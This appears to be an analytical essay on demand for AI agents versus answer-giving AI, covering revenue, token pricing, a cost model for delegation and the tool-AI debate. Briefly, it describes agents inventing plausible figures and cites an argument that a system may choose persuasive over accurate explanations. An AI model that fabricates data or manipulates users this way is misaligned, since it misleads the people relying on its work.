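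Enterprise DNA reports a Gartner forecast that firms would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. That deadline is still a year away, although Digital Applied gives an earlier one, saying the cancellations will happen before 2027. The growth in agent use at large firms doesn't contradict the forecast, because a firm can cancel 40% of its projects and still end the year with more agents than it had at the start.

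Enough projects disappoint for the forecast to come true. Genpact's respondents estimated that only 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded in the previous two years had delivered the expected value, according to EconoTimes, although that figure covers all AI, not just agents. But many firms are slow to give up on a project. In IBM's survey, only 46% of respondents outside the most successful group said they stopped or reduced investment in initiatives that failed to deliver. If the others keep paying, firms could cancel fewer than 40% of their agent projects even though more than 40% disappoint them.

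## Revenue, computing and product design

Customers' spending is in some ways better evidence of demand than managers' survey answers, because most of a firm's bill depends on how much work its AI systems do. Anthropic earns more than OpenAI from far fewer customers, mainly because several thousand organisations buy very large amounts of AI work from it. It is less clear how much of that work agents do, or how far the shift towards agents was the users' own choice.

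### Revenue per customer

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI brings in about $10 billion a quarter, a figure Mediasat attributes to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief. The last row of the table shows revenue per customer or user.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
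|---|---|---|
| Revenue per quarter | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Customers or users | About 40 million customers | 1.2 billion weekly users |
| Revenue per head | About $425 | About $8 |

Most of this 50-fold gap comes from comparing different things. Roughly 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing. Dividing OpenAI's revenue by its 100 million paying users gives about $100 each. This somewhat overstates what they pay, because OpenAI also earns money from advertising and from developers who use its API.

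Another reason Anthropic's average is misleading is that its large customers raise it. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that about 11,900 customers supplied 74% of revenue in the year to September 2026, or roughly $2.2 million each. The other 40 million supplied 26%, or about $230 each. If they also supplied 26% of third-quarter revenue, they paid about $110 each in that quarter, close to OpenAI's $100 per payer. Small customers of the two companies therefore seem to spend similar amounts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that just five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

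One customer can also be a company with many users. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Revenue per customer therefore doesn't show what a typical person spends.

Accounting choices also affect reported revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) explains that Anthropic makes nearly half its sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, and records their fees as an expense instead of subtracting them from revenue. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Subtracting the fees would lower revenue by about a sixth or more.

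These adjustments do not change the basic contrast between revenue and reach. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

### How much agents earn

Anthropic's securities filing divides revenue by how customers pay, not by product. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%). Usage-based charges include revenue from AI that only answers questions, and subscriptions include some revenue from agents. For example, a retailer whose website chatbot runs on Claude pays by usage even if the chatbot only answers questions, while a programmer may use Claude Code on a subscription.

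The clearest figure for a single agent is from February 2026, when Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for all of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). Agents as a whole accounted for at least 18% or so of revenue, because the Claude Code figure leaves out agents that other companies build on Claude and pay for through the API. Sacra estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so Claude Code would have to bring in about $14 billion a year to keep the same share. Anthropic credits its growth partly to Claude Code and Cowork, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, but without a newer breakdown nobody outside the company can say whether Claude Code's share has risen.

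The filing compares spending by individual users. In the third quarter, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. This compares an average with an extreme. If the other 95% of Claude Code users spent nothing, the average Claude Code user would spend as much as the average user without it. The real average is certainly higher, but the published ratio doesn't show by how much. The group without Claude Code can also include people who use Cowork, so its spending isn't limited to chat.

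Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). The measure excludes individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Growth this fast would be hard to achieve by giving more employees access to a chat product, but one request to an agent can set off dozens of calls to the model. However, a firm that built a popular chatbot on the API could show the same increase.

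More than half of Anthropic's customers who spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and its own applications, such as Claude Code or Cowork, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*. This makes it more likely that agents account for a good part of the increase.

OpenAI's $10 billion is harder to divide between answering and acting, because it is a single total and many subscriptions cover both ChatGPT and Codex. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at what an outside customer would pay at API prices, has been doubling roughly every month. But this internal use brings OpenAI no revenue.

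### What agents' tokens cost

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, counts the tokens used by agents separately from those used by people. In August 2026, agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as people and about 14 times as many as they had in February, according to PPC Land. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached, so customers paid much less for them.

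Cached tokens add up quickly. Suppose a company gives an agent a 20,000-token manual and a job that takes 30 steps. If the model receives the manual at every step, the manual alone adds 600,000 tokens to the total, of which 580,000 can be cached. Answering a single question about the manual uses little more than 20,000 tokens.

To see how the discount affects spending, suppose people use 100 tokens and agents use 500, of which 425 are cached. If a new token costs one unit and a cached token a tenth of a unit, the agents' tokens cost 75 units for the new ones and 42.5 for the cached ones, or 117.5 in total. The cost of the people's tokens depends on how many are cached.

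| Share of people's tokens that are cached | People's bill | Agents' bill | Agents' bill as a multiple of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 117.5 | 1.2 |
| Half | 55 | 117.5 | 2.1 |
| 85%, as for agents | 23.5 | 117.5 | 5.0 |

People who ask short, separate questions have little to cache, while a long conversation can reuse its earlier text. The cached share for people is therefore probably above zero but well below the 85% for agents, so at this discount customers would spend somewhat more in total on agents' use than on people's, perhaps about twice as much, but not five times. The calculation ignores the higher price of output, which for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is five times that of new input, according to Sacra. If output makes up more of people's new tokens than of agents', the gap in spending is even smaller.

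The 14-fold growth also overstates the rise in spending. On the same scale, agents used about 36 tokens in February. At constant prices, spending on them has risen 3.3-fold if none of those tokens were cached, or 14-fold if 85% were. PPC Land reports that cached tokens account for nearly all the relative growth in token use, which suggests that the true figure is closer to 3.3-fold.

OpenRouter is large, but its customers are mostly developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, reported that OpenRouter handled more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late November 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's API alone in October. The study found that multi-step agent work was the fastest-growing use on OpenRouter. But these data exclude people who ask questions in the ChatGPT app, so they cover a small and unusual group of users.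 According to Sacra, OpenRouter cautions that token volume doesn't directly correspond to requests, users or spending.

### Capacity is not demand

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. This implies that each unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

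The estimate combines chip sales with a measure of how well the chips run agents. It shows how much agent work the chips could do, but not how much customers ordered. The chips could instead be answering questions, training new models or sitting idle.

Purchases of chips and data centres show how much demand companies expect. Anthropic had signed commitments worth about $895 billion by early November, and it expects nearly half of that to fall due between 2031 and 2045. It has to reserve much of its computing power years before it knows how much customers will use, so these contracts are better evidence of its forecasts than of current demand.

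Short-term purchases of computing are more informative, because a company with plenty of spare capacity would be unlikely to pay higher prices for more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing at higher prices, which it blamed for most of the fall in its profit margin. But some of Anthropic's computing goes into developing models, so even this spending doesn't measure customer demand, let alone demand for agents.

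### Why prices are changing

Agents are difficult to sell for a flat monthly fee. People can only chat so much because they have to read the replies, go to meetings and sleep, but an agent can keep working the whole time. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, GitHub responded by changing its prices. On June 1, 2026, it began moving its programming assistant, Copilot, to credits based on token use and the price of each model. GitHub explained that it had been pricing a short chat question much like a coding session that ran on its own for hours.

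Copilot's credits cover both chat and agents, although paying customers can still get ordinary code suggestions without using credits. According to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to bring ChatGPT’s Work capabilities into regular chat*, OpenAI will count ChatGPT and Codex use towards a single token allowance on its Plus, Pro and Business plans from December 2026, except for chats with the quick Instant setting. Customers who use up this allowance can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy credits.

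For a subscriber, a quick question therefore uses none of the new allowance, while a difficult question sent to a more advanced model uses tokens that an agent could have used. The allowance distinguishes requests more by how much computing they need than by whether they ask for an answer or an action. A student who spends an evening on hard physics problems could have less of the allowance left for Codex the next day, even though the plan includes both uses.

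The shared limit should make choices between ChatGPT and Codex easier to observe, at least for OpenAI. Until now, subscribers who used Codex didn't necessarily have to give up anything in ChatGPT. Now, what they use first and what they buy extra credits for will be some evidence of what they value. But most subscribers may never reach the limit. OpenAI expects that most won't have to wait for their allowance to reset more often than they do now.

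Anthropic already charges its self-service Enterprise customers $20 per seat each month plus usage at API prices. Its service for hosting agents adds $0.08 for each hour an agent is active. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear. The Decoder considers a mixture of subscriptions and usage credits more likely, which OpenAI is introducing.

When companies charge by usage, revenue tracks what agents consume more closely, but it doesn't measure what their work is worth. The Decoder points out that an agent that spends two hours getting a task wrong uses more tokens than one that gets it right in five minutes. Anthropic would earn revenue from both. The Decoder also cites a report that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after which its chief operating officer questioned whether the extra use was producing more useful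 features for customers.

Anthropic estimated that lower prices reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so customers' use grew faster than their spending.

### When the product chooses

In September 2026, Anthropic began merging Claude's chat product with Cowork, its agent for office work. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users can now go from a simple question to a complex task in the same conversation. Anthropic offered the merged version first to individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. OpenAI also plans to add ChatGPT Work's abilities to regular chat, starting with a small group of users, and to keep Codex separate within its desktop app.

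Separate products for answering and acting gave researchers a crude but useful sign of what people wanted. Someone who opened Codex had decided to use an agent, even if they then asked it a question. In a merged product, a user might write, "I need to be in Lisbon on Friday." The system could reply with advice, search for fares and return a shortlist, or start filling in a booking form. If it starts on the form, the company may record agent use by someone who only wanted flight times.

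OpenAI's dots act without waiting for a request. A dot can watch a user's email and calendar for changes they may have missed, and it has its own cloud computer for browsing websites. Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, at no extra cost until January 13, 2027. A dot that checks a calendar overnight uses tokens even if its owner has forgotten about it. But the user must still confirm every payment a dot makes through OpenAI's wallet service, so purchases will be a clearer sign of what people choose than token use or active accounts.

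Companies could also help by publishing how often people explicitly ask for an action, how often they cancel one the system has started, and how many switch dots off. If OpenAI starts charging Enterprise customers for dots in January, the number of firms that keep them would be informative, because firms can keep a free product that is already switched on simply by not objecting.

Merging products can also reveal demand that already existed. Many people may never have learned what Cowork was, or may not have wanted to install another app for one spreadsheet. The number of agent users jumped when OpenAI moved Codex into ChatGPT's desktop app in July, and existing demand may partly explain the increase.

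### Have companies pushed agents on users?

AI companies have commercial reasons to promote agents. Anthropic earns more whenever a customer who pays by usage gives Claude another coding job, and OpenAI can sell credits or a more expensive plan to subscribers who use up their allowance. Anthropic records the computing it provides to free users as a sales and marketing cost, according to 华尔街见闻. Companies have less incentive to promote agents to customers on a fixed fee, because until those customers reach their limit, each extra task adds cost but no revenue. A company short of computing power has little reason to make these customers run agents they don't want.

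OpenAI's earlier consumer agents reportedly drew few users, even though the company could advertise them to hundreds of millions of people. It launched Operator, which could use a web browser, in January 2025, followed by ChatGPT agent in July and Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a conversation, in September. Their low use suggests that promotion alone does not create demand.

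It is much weaker evidence that consumers didn't want agents, because OpenAI restricted all three. At launch, only US subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use Operator. Plus subscribers could send ChatGPT agent only 40 messages a month, and Instant Checkout started with US sellers on Etsy. Few people would get used to delegating errands under those limits. The agents were also less capable than today's, so people may have tried them and gone back to doing the tasks themselves.

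OpenAI has done better with agents in 2026, but how much better depends on who counts as a potential user. The 35 million people who used Codex or ChatGPT Work each week in late September were about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If all of them were subscribers, they would be about a third of the 100 million people who now pay. The actual share may be lower because some agent users may not pay, but agents could still be fairly popular among subscribers while remaining rare among everyone else.

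Businesses offer a better test, because many pay for each task and can stop. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers, for example, have no long-term contract. In KPMG's August survey, 49% of leaders had scaled back agent projects when running costs exceeded the projects' value, according to PPC Land. Anthropic's established business customers nevertheless increased their spending about ninefold in a year. A sales campaign could persuade a firm to try an agent, but it is a poor explanation for why so many firms kept paying larger bills.

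However, the person who pays for an agent is often not the person who uses it. The Decoder describes managers who treat high token use as a sign of productivity, which encourages staff to run agents whether or not the work needs them. An office worker might prefer to ask a chatbot two questions and write the report alone, but use an agent because the department has a usage target. The firm's spending on that agent doesn't show that the worker wanted to delegate.

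## When delegating a task beats asking for an answer

Delegating a task makes sense when the time saved is worth more than the agent's fee plus the losses from its mistakes. The numbers below are invented, but they help explain why people readily delegate programming yet still mostly ask chatbots questions in their private lives.

The rule compares two ways of getting something done. A person can ask for an answer and then do the work, or tell an agent what to do and check the result. Delegating pays when

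*w*(*A* − *S* − *C*) > *k* + *q*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Delegating a task is better than asking for an answer when the value of the time saved exceeds the extra cost of running the agent plus the expected cost of its mistakes. The person catches some of those mistakes and redoes the work.

| Term | Meaning | Code change with tests | Choosing and buying insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* | Value of an hour | $60 | $60 |
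| *A* | Hours needed to finish the task with a good answer in hand | 3 | 0.5 |
| *S* | Hours to specify the task | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| *C* | Hours to check the result | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| *k* | Extra cost of the agent | $5 | $1 |
| *q* | Chance of an error | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *d* | Chance that checking catches the error | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| *R* | Cost of redoing the work | $60 | $10 |
| *L* | Loss from an uncaught error | $500 | $1,000 |
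| | **Value of time saved** | **$135** | **$6** |
| | **Expected cost** | **$25.80** | **$71.30** |

The programmer should delegate the change to the agent. Delegating saves two and a quarter hours, even after the 45 minutes it takes to describe the change and check it. The agent gets one change in five wrong, but the tests catch most of those errors.

The insurance buyer should ask for advice and then buy the policy themselves. The agent makes fewer mistakes here, but it saves only six minutes, and the buyer may not notice a missing type of cover until they make a claim.

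In a third case, a homeowner wants to know whether their policy covers a burst pipe. Once they have the answer, there is nothing left to do, so *A* is zero and the left side can't be positive, even if the agent is free and never makes mistakes.

The rule includes the agent's mistakes but not the person's own. In the insurance case, the agent leaves an uncaught error in 7% of purchases. If buyers acting on a chatbot's advice made equally costly mistakes in more than about 6.5% of purchases, delegating would be the better choice after all. An error rate that high is quite possible for someone who never reads the exclusions.

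### Why software came first

The programmer's tests matter as much as the agent's skill. Suppose there are no tests, so checking takes an hour and a half and catches only three errors in ten. Delegating now saves time worth $75 but has an expected cost of $78.60, so asking for an answer is slightly better than delegating, even though the agent's skill hasn't changed.

OpenAI gives similar reasons for software's early lead. A codebase provides the agent with clear context, and tests make its output easier to verify. Other office work often comes with little context, is hard to specify and has no clear standard for a correct result. In the rule's terms, *S* and *C* are higher for this work and *d* is lower.

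Tests also help developers train better models. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works efficiently only with automatic feedback. In programming, tests therefore help developers reduce a model's errors and then help users catch the rest.

Engineers may have taken up agents before lawyers because code is easier to check than legal work, but that isn't the only plausible reason. AI companies also employ many programmers, built their early agents for programmers, and wanted help with their own research. Agent use later grew in legal and sales departments, which suggests that people will delegate work without automatic tests once agents are good enough and easy to access.

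### How long checking takes

In *Management as AI superpower*, a post on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick proposes a similar rule and applies it to GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with experienced professionals. The professionals took seven hours on average to do a task and about one hour to check the AI's version. GPT-5.2 tied with or beat them 72% of the time. Mollick estimates that people who always tried the AI first, and did the work themselves when it failed, would save three hours per task.

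The saving works out to about four hours before counting the time needed to write the prompt, so the estimate seems to include roughly an hour for that. With two hours of overhead on a seven-hour task, trying the AI first saves time on average if it succeeds more than about 29% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the professional recognises every bad result. If they missed one in ten and their time was worth $60 an hour, an average loss of just under $7,000 from each one missed would wipe out the saving. That would be a large loss from an error in a slide deck, but not from one in a tax filing or a structural calculation. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* makes the same point about work that is hard to judge and expensive to get wrong.

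Some agent errors are especially hard to spot. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were 88% to 97% faster and 90% to 96% cheaper, but their work was worse, partly because they made things up. These errors are easy to miss because an invented sales figure, for example, looks just like a real one. Models have improved since then, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work at OpenAI that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

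Checking also includes any supervision while the agent runs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends designs that let users oversee an agent without watching it constantly, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegation. In the code example, 55 extra approvals at two minutes each would use up all the time saved. An agent that asks for fewer approvals saves time but may leave more mistakes for the final check.

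How well someone can check an AI's work depends on what they know. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experts reached a verified success in 15% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A failed attempt is therefore often easier for an expert to fix.

Knowing the subject seems to matter more than having a job in programming. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who knows how the books should balance may be better placed to delegate an accounting script than a programmer who doesn't. Johnston and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the move from assistance to delegation makes supervision, verification and coordination central to the value people get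 from AI.

### What better models, cheaper runs and easier checking would change

The table changes one or two terms at a time. Each cell gives the value of the time saved, followed by the expected cost.

| Change | Code change | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $135 against $25.80 | $6 against $71.30 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | $135 against $15.40 | $6 against $36.15 |
| Runs are free | $135 against $20.80 | $6 against $70.30 |
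| Checking takes half as long | $150 against $25.80 | $12 against $71.30 |
| Checking catches nine errors in ten | No change | $6 against $11.90 |
| Checking takes half as long and catches nine in ten | $150 against $25.80 | $12 against $11.90 |

Better checking is just enough to make delegating the insurance purchase worthwhile. A better model could make it worthwhile without better checking, but its error rate would have to fall from one purchase in ten to about one in 140. Delegating would also be worthwhile with today's agent if the buyer had the right to cancel a bad purchase and doing so cost less than about $67.

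Cheaper runs make almost no difference in either case. Once a run costs a dollar, making it free saves only a dollar, and the buyer still has to read the policy. This fits the argument of "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a working paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu. MIT Sloan describes its model as a race between the rapidly falling cost of automation and the persistent cost of human verification.

Price matters more to heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay. If an hour of work is worth $60, those agents would have to save 40 hours a day to justify the cost. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, and its researchers' time is worth far more, but few firms could ignore *k* at that level.

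In the same report, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on how much work is needed after a failure. In the code example, *R* is $60, which assumes that the programmer can fix a failed attempt in an hour. If the programmer has to start again, *R* is $180, and delegating saves money only if the agent fails less than about 61% of the time. Delegation would then narrowly save money at a 46% success rate, but not at 25%.

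If all these terms improved, people would delegate many more errands and much more office work. Demand for answers would remain strongest where people want to know or understand something, as the homeowner does. It would also persist where explaining a task takes as long as doing it. For example, someone writing to a bereaved friend may want advice on tone, but would have to tell an agent almost everything the letter should say. People may also keep asking for answers when a mistake would be serious and slow to appear, although better checking could reduce that demand.

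### Chains of steps

Applying the rule to each step of a job separately can underestimate the value of delegation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last. For example, a data scientist might define the question, have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then check only the report before presenting it.

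In the model, a person retries the chain until it succeeds, so the expected checking time is the time per attempt divided by the chance that every step succeeds. One example has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check AI's attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two take less effort for a person and the third takes less for AI, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI does all three, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, but each attempt takes just 4 units to check, so the expected total is 15.6. AI ends up doing a step it usually gets wrong because handing that step back to a person would break up the sequence of AI steps.

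The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, it is best for a person to do all four, at a cost of 28. If the steps that suit AI are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, and the cost falls to about 24. Better models may therefore make little difference for a while, then suddenly make it worthwhile to give AI a longer chain of steps.

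Usage data fit the model. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with early data on Claude and found that steps done by AI cluster more than they would by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours were done by AI were also more likely to be done by AI. For most occupations, a language model had to supply the order of the tasks, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may share some other feature that makes them suitable for AI.

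The model assumes that the final check reveals any failure in the chain, which amounts to setting *d* at 1. But a manager reading a polished report may not notice that the agent used last year's customer list. If such errors get through, long chains are less attractive than the model suggests.

Speeding up a few steps may also do little for the finished product. Johnston and colleagues cite a study of coding tools by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that large gains on individual tasks carried over only partly to final output because people still had to do the later work.

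### Who gains from AI that acts

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how an economy changes when AI can work alone and when it can only advise. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, whose time is scarce. Autonomous AI can do the routine work or help with the hard problems, while non-autonomous AI can only help with the hard problems.

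Total output is higher with autonomous AI. This agrees with the left side of the rule, since AI that only advises leaves people to do the work. But the result is unsurprising, because autonomous AI can do everything advisory AI can and more.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it gives them expert help without competing for their jobs. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it for routine work. The least knowledgeable end up worse off if autonomous AI knows only as much as routine workers, but they gain too if it knows as much as experts, because expert help becomes cheap. Ide and Talamàs conclude that regulating AI's autonomy involves a trade-off between output and inequality.

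The model doesn't test the right-hand side of the rule. In the model, people and AI either solve a problem or fail to, and nobody mistakes a wrong solution for a correct one. Adding that risk would reduce the advantage of autonomous AI, especially in work where mistakes are hard to see.

### Tasks without a clear test

Whether delegation spreads far beyond software depends partly on how well AI learns to do work that has no clear test of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

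AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* includes two case studies as evidence. Researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had already found many of the same faults when reviewing their own work, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. An automatic check is of limited use if the agent can't fix the faults it identifies. Two cases are a small sample, though, and the original authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

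METR found a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that models designed for them were useful.

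The opposing view is that rapid progress will soon close the gap. A separate METR investigation found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, largely because AI was helping with the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further progress. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, AI will fully automate its own improvement in less than a year. Such a system might quickly overcome today's weaknesses in judgement.

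But the speed-up doesn't show that open-ended work is catching up. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the finding applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that the length of real tasks agents could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. Even so, agents' success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months, and many of those tasks were presumably messy. There is little reason to think the current gap between clear-cut and open-ended work is permanent.

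Even if the gap closes, users may be slow to notice. Suppose an agent's error rate when buying insurance falls from 10% to 1%, and the buyer's checks catch three errors in ten. After 20 purchases, the buyer will most likely have caught no errors at either rate. A programmer with good tests would notice the same improvement in a coding agent within days. For work that is hard to check, people may need published error rates, or a company that pays for its agent's mistakes, before they will delegate.

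### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every hour of work as something to avoid, but people enjoy some of it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's preferences reflected the value of taking part as well as trust and financial benefit. Someone who likes planning holidays may not want even a very good agent to do it. Participants also distinguished between letting AI carry out the work and letting it make important decisions. For example, a couple might happily let an agent book the hotels but want to choose the country themselves.

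People also learn by doing the work. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned a new programming library with or without AI assistance. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and finished only slightly faster, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it doesn't show that delegating is worse for learning than asking. But any loss of learning could matter more over time, because people who learn less from the work may later be less able to check an agent's results.

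Responsibility is harder to quantify. A doctor who signs a discharge letter is responsible for it no matter who drafted it, and may want to write it personally even when an agent would make fewer mistakes. Employers can also make the decision for their staff by forbidding agents or requiring them. When agents are required, the firm may gain from the extra output while the employee spends the evening checking it.

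## Whether demand for answers could sustain AI that does not act

Most people who use ChatGPT ask it for information, advice or text and take any action themselves. If that is mainly what people want, developers might not need to build agents for them. The argument has three premises:

1. Most people mainly want answers from AI.
2. An AI system can give good answers without pursuing goals in the world.
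3. A system that doesn't pursue goals in the world is safer than one that does.

If all three are true, developers could serve much of the market with tool AI. Selling answers would also have to earn enough to keep tool AI about as capable as the agents it competes with.

### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his review of a charity concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. He used the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by working out which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate these steps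 in most software, so he expected that they could also make very advanced AI report its plans instead of executing them.

Karnofsky distinguished tools, which would have no goals of their own, from oracles. He read a 2012 paper on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom as assuming an agent that has its own goals but is confined so that it can only answer questions. The safety of such a system depends on the confinement.

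Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute objected that explaining a plan is much harder than it sounds. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he imagines a system that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People can't tell whether the protein would work by reading the sequence. If developers therefore require an explanation that users will accept, the system has to choose between explanations by predicting their effect on the user, and the most persuasive explanation may not be the most accurate.

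Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes many AI services, each doing a bounded task, as an alternative to both tools and general agents. A booking service would act, but its job would end with the booking. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as taking for granted that concerns about the dangers of agents are important.

The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests using it to help scientists, check actions proposed by agents, and support research on safer advanced AI.

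*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could keep such a system honest. Developers would record most text as claims that somebody made. For example, the training data might record that a doctor wrote that a drug works, and the system would separately estimate whether it does. This should let the system learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training would also use a fixed set of data and never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Today's chatbots, by contrast, learn partly from people's ratings, which can reward flattery.

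The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The paper groups the possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They don't measure either value. The result also excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

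### Why developers might build agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, and that they will also earn more because people want results. A traveller wants to reach the destination, and directions are only a means of getting there. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If human approval takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. Yudkowsky similarly notes that a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, because getting the driver's advice would be more trouble than it was worth.

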